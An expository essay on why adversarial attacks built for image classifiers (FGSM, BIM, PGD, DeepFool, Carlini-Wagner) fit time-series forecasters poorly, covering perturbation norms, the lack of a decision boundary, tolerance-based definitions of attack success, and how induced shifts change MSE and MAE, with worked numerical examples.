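# Why adversarial attacks designed for image classifiers fit time-series forecasting poorly: error measures, perturbation size and stealthiness

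## Forecasters, and the attacks borrowed from image classification

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's. Researchers increasingly use deep neural networks for it, but small, deliberate changes to a network's input can make its output badly wrong. This weakness was first found in image recognition. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure for finding one is called an adversarial attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. They changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but a network that had recognised the originals labelled the altered versions "ostrich".

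Research on attacking forecasters came later and took most of its methods from this work on images.

### What a forecaster does

A time series is a list of readings $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_T$ taken at regular intervals. Each reading may be a single number or several, such as temperature, pressure and humidity at the same moment. A forecaster takes a window of $L$ consecutive readings and predicts the next $H$, where $H$ is the horizon. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, call $L = H = 96$ a standard setting. With hourly data, this means using four days of readings to predict the next four days.

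To train the model, researchers slide the window along the series one step at a time. The first training pair has readings 1 to 96 as input and readings 97 to 192 as the correct answer. The second pair starts at reading 2, and continuing to the end of the series gives $N = T - L - H + 1$ pairs. A series of 1,000 readings yields 809 pairs. Two successive input windows share 95 of their 96 readings, and a reading well inside the series appears in 96 input windows.

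Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the forecasts $\hat y$ lie close to the true values $y$ on average. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error, and researchers report the mean absolute error beside it:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_h - y_h)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\hat y_h - y_h|.$$

If a three-step forecast misses by 1, 1 and 4, its MAE is 2 and its MSE is 6. A forecast that misses by 2 at every step has the same MAE but an MSE of 4, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Benchmark figures average these errors over all the windows in a test set.

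The numbers usually refer to standardised data. The researcher subtracts the mean of the training data from each reading and divides the result by the standard deviation, to make variables in different units comparable. If temperatures average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 30 becomes 2, and a change of 0.1 on the new scale is half a degree.

Even a good forecaster makes some error on unaltered input, and any damage from an attack adds to this clean error. Su and colleagues measured the clean error of four recent models on ETTh1, a benchmark of readings from electricity transformers, and found MSEs between 0.377 and 0.446.

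### Access and size

An attacker's options depend first on what the attacker knows. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines white-box access as unrestricted access to the model's parameters, its dataset and anything else about it. Mainly, this lets the attacker compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one number for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, can calculate it with little compute.

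A black-box attacker, who lacks access to the model's internals, can submit inputs, look at the outputs and search without gradients. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that with full access, and try the altered inputs on the real target. This second method often works because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, networks with different architectures or different training data misclassify a fair share of the same altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give this transfer as a reason to assume white-box access. Su and colleagues generate perturbations from each of their four forecasting models and test them on that model and the other three.

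The attacker also needs a measure of how large a perturbation $\delta$ is. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The maximum norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is its ordinary length. In a window of three readings, the perturbation $(0.3, -0.4, 0)$ has a maximum norm of 0.4 and a Euclidean norm of 0.5. If the attacker also moves the third reading by 0.4, the maximum norm stays at 0.4 while the Euclidean norm rises to about 0.64. The gap widens with longer windows. A change of 0.1 to each of 96 readings has a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.98. A budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed, is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the units.

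For images, both norms approximate how noticeable a change would be to a person. Carlini and Wagner use them for this reason, though they acknowledge that no such distance perfectly measures human perception.

### Spending a fixed budget

An image classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. The standard training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. Raising this loss lowers that probability, and if it falls far enough, the predicted label changes to another class.

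The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives it from the behaviour of linear models. A linear model's output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $w^\top \eta$. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the output rises most when every input changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the output then rises by $\varepsilon m n$. This rise grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so many invisible changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

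Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss $J$ in place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

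One large step can overshoot when the loss surface bends. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_k, y)\big)\big\}.$$

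Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, and each step changed a pixel's value by 1. At a budget of 16, the rule for the number of steps gives 20, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the permitted range and move back if that helps the attack. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the iterative perturbations were finer than those of FGSM and confused the classifier more often, though BIM stopped improving at budgets above about 48.

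In this form, both methods are untargeted, meaning that they make the true class less likely without specifying which class replaces it. Kurakin and colleagues found the resulting mistakes uninteresting on ImageNet, where the classifier might confuse one breed of sled dog with another. For a targeted attack, they lowered the loss for a class they chose instead of raising the loss for the true class. By choosing the class with the lowest predicted probability, they could make the network mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

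Projected gradient descent (PGD) is close to BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat every attack of this kind as an attempt to solve one problem, in which $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

PGD takes a gradient step, projects the result back onto the permitted set, and repeats. Under a maximum-norm budget, projection is the same as BIM's clipping. Under a Euclidean budget, it scales any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ down to length $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues also start the search from random points inside the budget, so that the result does not depend on one unlucky starting point. They ran 100,000 such starts for each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack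 relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two sets of small images under cross-entropy loss, so the conjecture may not hold for forecasters.

Papers use the name PGD loosely. The version in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) starts from the unaltered input, which makes it the same attack as BIM.

FGSM, BIM and PGD are all fixed-budget attacks. The attacker chooses the budget $\varepsilon$ first, does as much damage as possible within it, and then checks whether the label has changed. Kurakin and colleagues stress that none of their methods guarantees a changed label.

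### Looking for the smallest change

In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker instead fixes the outcome, a wrong label, and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013, but their solver was slow.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), rests on a piece of school geometry. Take a linear classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. The points where $f(x) = 0$ form a flat surface, the decision boundary. The shortest way across runs at right angles to that surface, and the perturbation that just reaches it is

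$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -2$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the score is 5 and the formula gives $r = (-0.6, -0.8)$, a perturbation of length 1. No shorter perturbation reaches the boundary. A real network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool uses a linear approximation of the network at the current point. It steps to the boundary of that approximation and repeats the process until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the input crosses the real boundary. With more than two classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to each competing class at every step and moves toward the nearest.

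DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier, but it came much closer than FGSM. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest perturbation size that fooled the network on 90% of images.

The Carlini-Wagner attack aims at a chosen class $t$. Ideally one would minimise the size of $\delta$ subject to the condition that the classifier outputs $t$, but a label jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition by a function $f$ that is zero or less only when the classifier does output $t$, and minimise a sum:

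$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, then $f = 3$, and the optimiser can lower $f$ by narrowing the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches its minimum of zero once the two logits are equal, and after that only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. With a larger $\kappa$, $f$ keeps falling until the target leads by $\kappa$. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the report on a software library of such attacks, also gives an untargeted version, in which any wrong class counts as success.

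The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to succeeding relative to keeping the perturbation small. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. The procedure therefore searches for the smallest $c$ that works, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. A change of variables keeps each pixel within the valid range of 0 to 1. The optimiser works on an unrestricted $w$ and sets pixel $i$ to $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$.

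Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for $f$. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier researchers had mostly used, and the best gave perturbations about a third as large.

### From images to series

Carrying the fixed-budget attacks over to forecasting takes two substitutions, as Su and colleagues describe. The window takes the place of the image, and MSE takes the place of cross-entropy. FGSM becomes

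$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{MSE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big),$$

and BIM and PGD change in the same way.

For example, suppose a toy forecaster predicts the next value from three readings by the rule $\hat y = 0.5x_1 - 0.2x_2 + 0.6x_3$. For the window $(1, 2, 3)$ the forecast is 1.9. If the true value is 1.5, the squared error is 0.16. Because the forecast is already too high, raising it increases the loss, so the signs of the loss gradient are $(+, -, +)$. With a budget of 0.1, changing each reading by 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the window $(1.1, 1.9, 3.1)$. The forecast becomes 2.03, and the squared error rises to about 0.28.

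Nguyen and Raff also applied attacks from image classification to regression models, which output a number instead of a class. They gave the attacker full access to the model and limited the perturbation to a maximum norm of 0.1 on normalised inputs. FGSM took one step of 0.1, and PGD took ten steps of 0.025 within the same limit. Su and colleagues credit Mode and Hoque with transferring FGSM and BIM to three kinds of forecasting network, and Heinrich and co-authors with using PGD against wind power forecasts.

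Adapting DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack to forecasting takes more than a new loss, because both define success as a change of class label and forecasts have no class labels.

In *Fre-CW*, which adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to forecasters, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that classification and forecasting differ in kind. A classifier has a clear decision boundary, so the attacker needs only the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. Researchers score forecasts by MAE and MSE against the true sequence, and even a small perturbation can affect these scores. However, a perturbation that is too small may not cause substantial error, and a larger one may be easy to detect. They conclude that an attack on a forecaster has to limit the size of the perturbation directly.

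## The missing decision boundary

Feng and colleagues base their argument on the decision boundary, which a classifier has and a forecaster lacks. How much this difference matters depends on what an attacker uses the boundary for. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) precisely describes FGSM, DeepFool and several other attacks in one framework and extends it to regression.

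### Margin and budget

Let $f_l(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $l$, and let $k$ be the class with the highest score on the unaltered input. After a perturbation $\delta$, the margin is

$$L(x,\delta) = f_k(x+\delta) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x+\delta),$$

the lead of the original class over its nearest rival. If three classes score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5. The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive. At zero the input lies on the decision boundary, and below zero the attack has succeeded.

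An attacker needs a negative margin and also a change that nobody notices. Balda and colleagues first express the second need through an "oracle" classifier, which stands for the human eye and must not change its label. Since nobody can write this oracle down, they replace it with a budget, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. They also replace the margin with its linear approximation around $x$. The attacker then looks for a $\delta$ with

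$$L(x,0) + \delta^\top \nabla L(x,0) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Such a $\delta$ may not exist. Whether it does depends on how far a perturbation within the budget can lower the linear approximation, and the answer is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. For a vector of slopes $g$, the dual norm is

$$\|g\|_* = \max\{a^\top g : \|a\|_p \le 1\},$$

the largest change that a perturbation of size one can produce in a linear function with those slopes. Under a maximum-norm budget, where the best perturbation is the one FGSM uses, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. Under a Euclidean budget, the dual norm is the ordinary length. For the slopes $(3, -4)$ these are 7 and 5.

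It follows that, to first order, no attack succeeds if

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x,0)\|_* < L(x,0).$$

This holds because no permitted $\delta$ can make $\delta^\top \nabla L$ smaller than $-\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_*$, so the approximated margin is at least $L - \varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_*$, which is positive. Equivalently, a perturbation must have size at least $L/\|\nabla L\|_*$ to reach the boundary. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, had already proved this. The result is exact for a linear model, but a neural network is nonlinear, so a classifier that passes the test may still have an adversarial example within the budget.

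Because the attacker cannot always meet both conditions, Balda and colleagues keep one as a constraint and optimise the other. This gives two problems:

$$\min_\delta\; L + \delta^\top\nabla L \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; L + \delta^\top\nabla L \le 0.$$

On the left, the attacker does the most damage possible within a budget. If the attacker raises the training loss instead of lowering the margin, and uses the maximum norm, the solution is FGSM. On the right, the attacker makes the smallest change that succeeds, which is a single step of DeepFool. For the same function and norm, the two solutions point in the same direction and differ only in length. FGSM may fail to change the label, and DeepFool may need a change that people can see.

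Balda and colleagues carry over only the budget-constrained problem to regression, maximising the squared distance between the model's output and the correct answer subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. "There is no natural margin in regression tasks," they remark, but they treat this as a simplification. An attacker on a regression model needs only a large change in the output, whereas a large change in a classifier's scores may leave the label unchanged or even push the input further from the boundary.

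### One model, two tasks

For example, a linear model might predict the next value of a series from the last three, with weights $(0.2, -0.3, 1.1)$. If the last three readings are $(10, 12, 11)$, the forecast is $2 - 3.6 + 12.1 = 10.5$. The true next value is 11.

Suppose first that an operator uses the model only to sound an alarm when the forecast exceeds 10. The forecast is 10.5, and the alarm correctly sounds. An attacker wants to silence it and may change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$. The dual norm of the weights is $0.2 + 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.6$, so the attacker can lower the forecast by at most $1.6\varepsilon$. Silencing the alarm therefore requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $0.5/1.6 = 0.3125$.

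Now suppose the operator uses the forecast itself. The forecast is already 0.5 too low, and the same perturbation lowers it further, so the worst absolute error is $0.5 + 1.6\varepsilon$, which rises as soon as $\varepsilon$ exceeds zero.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Lowest forecast | Alarm | Worst absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.50 | sounds | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 10.42 | sounds | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 10.34 | sounds | 0.66 |
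| 0.2 | 10.18 | sounds | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 10.02 | sounds | 0.98 |
| 0.3125 | 10.00 | silent | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 9.86 | silent | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 9.70 | silent | 1.30 |

An attacker who targets the alarm gains nothing from a budget of 0.3, and gains no more from a budget of 0.5 than from one of 0.3125. If the attacker targets the forecast instead, every extra 0.1 of budget adds 0.16 to the error, so no row of the last column stands out from the others.

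Some perturbations, however, reduce a forecaster's error. If the attacker moves each reading by 0.3 in the opposite direction, the forecast rises to 10.98 and is almost perfect. But even a tiny perturbation increases the error if it pushes the forecast away from the true value.

### Which attacks need a boundary

Written out in full, the case against the borrowed attacks runs as follows:

1. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, which happens at a decision boundary.
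2. A forecaster's error varies continuously with its input, so no boundary marks success.
3. The attacks designed for image classifiers rely on the boundary.
4. These attacks therefore do not suit forecasters as they stand, and an attacker has to limit the size of the perturbation directly.

The example supports the statements about labels and errors. The claim that the attacks rely on the decision boundary is true for minimum-norm attacks but not for fixed-budget ones.

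DeepFool looks for the nearest input that meets a given condition. If the condition is that the error rises, every positive $\varepsilon$ in the example meets it, so there is no smallest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a related problem. It minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f$, where $f$ stops falling once the attack has succeeded. For an attack on the alarm, let $f$ be the amount by which the forecast exceeds 10, or zero if it does not. With $c = 0.5$ the forecast falls to about 10.17, the alarm still sounds, and the attacker tries a larger $c$. From about $c = 0.75$ upwards the forecast stays at 10, because $f$ cannot fall below zero.

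An attacker who wants a bad forecast might replace $f$ with the negative squared error. With $c = 0.5$ the forecast falls to about 9.5, and with $c = 0.7$ to 2.9. From about $c = 0.75$ the sum has no minimum, because each increase in the perturbation lowers the error term by more than it raises the size term. A real network's output would probably not change without limit like this. But $c$ would still determine the size of the perturbation, and the attacker would have no change of label to guide the choice of $c$.

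Feng and colleagues adapt the Carlini-Wagner attack by changing both parts of the sum. They replace the class-based function with the MSE between the forecast and a target sequence, and the penalty on size with PGD's projection back into a neighbourhood of the real window, so the attack has a fixed budget. They still optimise the loss directly, and they credit this with better results than methods that use only the gradient's signs.

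FGSM, BIM and PGD have always used a fixed perturbation budget, and they don't use the margin. In a table of existing attacks, Balda and colleagues list cross-entropy as the function that all three maximize, and the margin as the function that DeepFool uses. Cross-entropy is continuous, like MSE. The decision boundary matters only after the attack, when the researcher counts how many labels have changed.

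Fixed-budget attacks arguably suit forecasters better than classifiers. Any increase in a forecast's MSE is damage in the measure that researchers report, whereas raising the cross-entropy on an image achieves nothing if the label stays the same, as with the budget of 0.3 against the alarm. The advice to limit the size of the perturbation directly is sound, but anyone who uses PGD already follows it.

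The missing boundary does make the results of these attacks harder to read. For a classifier, a researcher can report the share of inputs that an attack fools at a given $\varepsilon$, or the average distance to the boundary. Balda and colleagues propose the average of $L/\|\nabla L\|_*$ over a test set as a measure of robustness. A forecaster has no $L$ to put in the numerator. What remains is a limit on the damage. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of every forecast step with respect to every input value, then to first order

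$$\|J\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p \to 2},$$

where the operator norm $\|J\|_{p\to 2}$ is the largest Euclidean change in the forecast that a perturbation of size one can produce. For a forecast of a single step it equals the dual norm, 1.6 in the example. This is the theorem's inequality without a margin to compare it with. It gives the rate at which damage grows, and somebody still has to decide how much damage is too much.

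The theory of defences has a similar gap. For two classes, *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) relates training a model on perturbed inputs to a penalty on the perimeter of the decision region. The analysis extends to regression, but it is not obvious what the perimeter would mean there.

### Putting a boundary back

Even for classifiers, researchers have no agreed definition of an adversarial example. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, quotes Goodfellow's preferred definition: an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make the model commit a mistake. Goodfellow doesn't require the attack to succeed, because the error rate on adversarial examples would then always be 100%. The definition carries over to forecasting except for the word "mistake", because almost every forecast is somewhat wrong, while a label is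 either right or wrong.

The obvious repair is to fix a tolerance and count any larger change in the output as a success. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which deals with networks that compute numbers from images, requires the output to move by at least $\theta$:

$$\|N(\phi(x)) - N(x)\| \ge \theta,$$

where $N$ is the network and $\phi(x)$ the altered image. The attack then minimises $\theta - \|N(\phi(x)) - N(x)\|$. Since $\theta$ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, and the attacker is simply maximising the change in the output. The threshold serves only to decide afterwards whether the attack has worked, much as the label does for FGSM. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) likewise defines an adversarial example as a nearby input whose output is "distinguishable" from the original one, and for regression a threshold decides what is distinguishable.

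A tolerance also brings back the minimum-norm problem. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework for assessing models from the outside, looks for the nearest input whose output leaves a band around the original prediction:

$$\min_{x_c}\, d(x_0, x_c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_c) \notin [f(x_0) - \lambda\sigma,\; f(x_0) + \lambda\sigma].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity to be predicted, and the user chooses $\lambda$. For a house that the model values at \$10,000, with $\sigma = 10$ and $\lambda = 100$, the band runs from \$9,000 to \$11,000. The user can set different tolerances above and below, or count only changes in one direction. Because a band has two edges, two margins replace the single margin used in classification. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) makes this replacement explicitly when it extends a method for certifying classifier explanations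 to regression, with one limit on how far the output can rise and another on how far it can fall.

A tolerance band around the forecast gives DeepFool a boundary to target, but the distance to that boundary depends on the chosen tolerance. In the three-weight example, a tolerance of 0.5 gives a smallest perturbation of 0.3125 in the maximum norm, a tolerance of 0.25 gives 0.156, and a tolerance of 1 gives 0.625. For this linear model, the "distance to failure" is always the tolerance divided by 1.6, so it depends only on the model's sensitivity and the tolerance the researcher chose. The tolerance is useful when it reflects how much deviation a user of the forecast can accept, and arbitrary otherwise.

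Su and colleagues use two thresholds, and they apply them to the error instead of the change in output. In their definition, a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ is adversarial for a window $x$ with true continuation $y$ if

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) > \gamma, \qquad \xi \le \gamma.$$

The error measure is $\ell$, and the thresholds $\xi$ and $\gamma$ mark acceptable and unacceptable forecasts. The attack has to turn an acceptable forecast into an unacceptable one.

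The gap between the thresholds sets the minimum amount by which a successful attack must raise the error. In the example, the clean forecast has an absolute error of 0.5. If both thresholds are 0.51, a perturbation just above 0.006 is enough to succeed, though it adds only about 0.01 to the error. With $\xi = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, success requires an error above 0.9, so the attacker needs an $\varepsilon$ above 0.25, and a successful attack on any window raises the error by more than 0.3. The choice of $\xi$ also determines which windows can be attacked. With $\xi = 0.4$, this window has no adversarial perturbation, however much the error rises, because the clean forecast is already unacceptable.

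It would make sense for the operator of the forecaster to set both thresholds. In their experiments, though, Su and colleagues make little explicit use of them. They state that ordinary training achieves the first condition in practice and that maximising the loss achieves the second. Neither is certain, because training lowers the average error but still leaves some windows with poor forecasts, and an attack that maximises the loss may fall short of $\gamma$. Their main tables give the average rise in error over a test set, but a count of windows that cross from acceptable to unacceptable error would match the definition more closely. In one case, they adapted PGD so that overlapping windows received consistent perturbations, and the MSE of the forecaster SegRNN on road traffic data fell from 0.694 to 0.688. At least some of those perturbations cannot have been adversarial under the definition,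 which requires the error to rise.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, set a tolerance for forecasters that output a probability distribution for each future step. They compare distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two bell curves of the same width whose centres lie 0.48 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 0.48. With $\varepsilon$ for the size of the input change and $\tau$ for the tolerance (Yoon and colleagues use other letters), a forecaster is robust at a window if

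$$d < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; W_1(\mu_t, \mu'_t) < \tau \quad\text{for every future step } t.$$

Here $d$ measures the change to the input, $\mu_t$ is the distribution forecast from the altered input, and $\mu'_t$ is the distribution the forecaster should have produced. The condition applies to each step separately, so a 96-hour forecast that is badly wrong in a single hour fails it, even though the average error might barely change.

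Yoon and colleagues allow the correct forecast, $\mu'_t$, to change with the input. If $k$ new readings arrive, the forecaster should predict from a later starting point, so $\mu'_t$ is the earlier forecast shifted by $k$ steps. But when an attacker adds small amounts to existing readings, $\mu'_t$ is the original forecast, so the forecast ideally should not change.

### The largest deviation within a budget

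An adversarial example for regression can be defined without an error threshold. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, observe that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack and no natural margins. They define an adversarial example as the input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that causes the largest deviation in the output. By this definition, every window has an adversarial example at every $\varepsilon$ unless the forecaster ignores its input, so the useful measure is the size of the deviation. That size still depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

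"Deviation" also needs a reference point. Yu and colleagues describe the largest deviation in the model's output, but their formula maximises the loss against the true value. In their earlier paper, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar measure the change from the model's output on the unperturbed input, so the attacker does not need to know the true value. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of large pretrained forecasters, allows either reference, or a sequence that the attacker has chosen.

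In the three-weight example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can shift the forecast by 0.48 in either direction. Both perturbations move it equally far from the clean forecast, but one leaves an error of 0.98 relative to the true value and the other an error of 0.02. An attacker who does not know the true value cannot tell which perturbation gives the larger error, and a researcher who reports only the deviation from the clean forecast would count a near-perfect forecast as a successful attack.

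### How far a forecast ought to move

Nguyen and Raff raise an objection that applies to every definition that treats the clean forecast as the ideal. A small perturbation should not change a classifier's output, but it has to change a regression model's output, because the quantity being predicted depends on the inputs. If last night's electricity demand had been slightly lower, the best forecast for tonight would probably be slightly lower too. A model whose output never changed would be immune to every attack, but it would be useless for forecasting. Nguyen and Raff add that several provable defences for classifiers depend on the ideal of zero change, and they see no obvious way to adapt these defences to regression.

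They propose to compare the model with the true relationship $f^*$ between inputs and outputs. A defence should not penalise the model when

$$|f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x+\Delta)| \le |f^*(x) - f^*(x+\Delta)|.$$

Because $f^*$ is unknown, one training method estimates the permitted change in output from the training data. For each training input, it finds the nearest neighbour and uses the difference between their known target values as the permitted change. During training, it samples random perturbations up to $\beta$ times the distance to that neighbour and penalises the model only when its output changes by more than the permitted amount.

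Suppose, in the example, that the nearest training window differs by 0.2 in the maximum norm and its next value differs by 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty covers perturbations up to 0.2, which can shift the forecast by as much as 0.32, but only shifts larger than 0.25 are penalised.

The threshold here varies from input to input and comes largely from the data, although the defender still chooses $\beta$ and the weight of the penalty. Nguyen and Raff relate it to a local Lipschitz condition, a limit $K_x$ on how fast the output may change near $x$. A single limit for all inputs would have to be loose enough for the steepest region, so it would protect flatter regions poorly. But with local limits, the defender has to estimate a separate one at every point, which Nguyen and Raff expect to be hardest in the tails of the distribution. For a forecaster, those tails would include heatwaves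 and market crashes, when forecasts may matter most.

Nguyen and Raff test their defence by scoring the perturbed output against the original answer. This assumes that the perturbation has not changed the true response, which they acknowledge is "not absolutely true". The assumption is a good one for a forecaster under attack, because an attacker who falsifies yesterday's meter readings changes the record but not tonight's demand.

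But this makes the objection more serious, because even a forecaster that had learned $f^*$ perfectly would treat the false readings as real and miss the true value. A perfect image classifier would still classify an invisibly perturbed image correctly, since the picture shows the same object. Part of the error caused by any attack on a forecaster is therefore error that false data would cause even in a perfect model, and only the rest is evidence of a defect. A rise in MSE does not separate the two. Nguyen and Raff's allowance is meant to separate them, but it works only to the extent that the nearest neighbour is representative.

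### Boundaries that come from decisions

People usually make forecasts to act on them, and some actions are all or nothing. A grid operator switches on reserve power or leaves it off. A trader buys or sells. The forecaster and the decision rule together form a classifier with a margin and a decision boundary, so the theorem of Balda and colleagues applies to the pair. If the alarm in the example switches on reserve power when the forecast exceeds 10, the attacker needs a budget of 0.3125 to keep the reserve off on a night when demand reaches 11. DeepFool also works again without modification. The smallest successful perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.43, and most of it is in the last reading, which has the largest weight.

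The operator chooses this threshold for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as the capacity of a power line, so it is less arbitrary than a tolerance that a researcher picks for an experiment. But robustness depends heavily on it. If the reserve comes on above 10.4, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and a budget of 0.0625 is enough. If it comes on above 9, the attacker needs 0.9375. The forecaster, the window and the error at any given budget are the same in both cases, so MAE and MSE alone don't show the difference.

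The attacker can exploit the boundary only by knowing or guessing the rule. Yoon and colleagues allow for attackers who have a particular use of the forecast in mind. Their attacker picks a statistic of the forecast and drives it towards a chosen value. For share prices, the statistic might be the price of an option to buy or sell. Yoon and colleagues define robustness in terms of distributions partly because the defender does not know which statistic the attacker will pick.

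Many decisions have no boundary, though. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a retailer who uses demand forecasts to decide how many units of each item to buy. If the right order is 1,000 units, ordering 980 costs the retailer a little and ordering 700 costs much more. The loss grows with the error, so the attacker faces the situation in the last column of the table.

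## MAE and MSE as the attacker's goal and as the measure of damage

Forecasts have no class labels to flip, so researchers judge an attack by how much it raises the MSE or the MAE, and they usually design the attack to maximise one of the two. An attack that raises one measure can lower the other. Computing either also requires the true future values, which a real attacker doesn't have.

### What a shift does to the squared error

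Let $e_h = \hat y_h - y_h$ be the clean error at step $h$, and let $d_h$ be the induced shift, the change in the forecast that the perturbation causes. After the attack the error is $e_h + d_h$, and its square is $e_h^2 + 2e_hd_h + d_h^2$. Subtracting the clean squared error and averaging over the horizon gives

$$\Delta\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(2e_hd_h + d_h^2\big).$$

This holds exactly for any forecaster. The term $d_h^2$ is never negative, but the cross term $2e_hd_h$ is negative whenever the shift points towards the true value. Such a shift improves the forecast unless it overshoots the true value by at least the original error. If the clean forecast is 1 too high, a shift of $-0.5$ halves the error, a shift of $-2$ leaves it the same size with the opposite sign, and a shift of $-3$ doubles its size.

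Because of the cross term, the same shift also increases the squared error more where the model was already wrong. A shift of 0.2 away from the true value adds 0.04 to the squared error if the clean forecast was exact, 0.44 if it was off by 1, and 1.24 if it was off by 3. The absolute error rises by 0.2 in all three cases. An attacker who maximises MSE therefore has a strong incentive to target the steps that the model already forecasts badly, where a user may already distrust the forecast.

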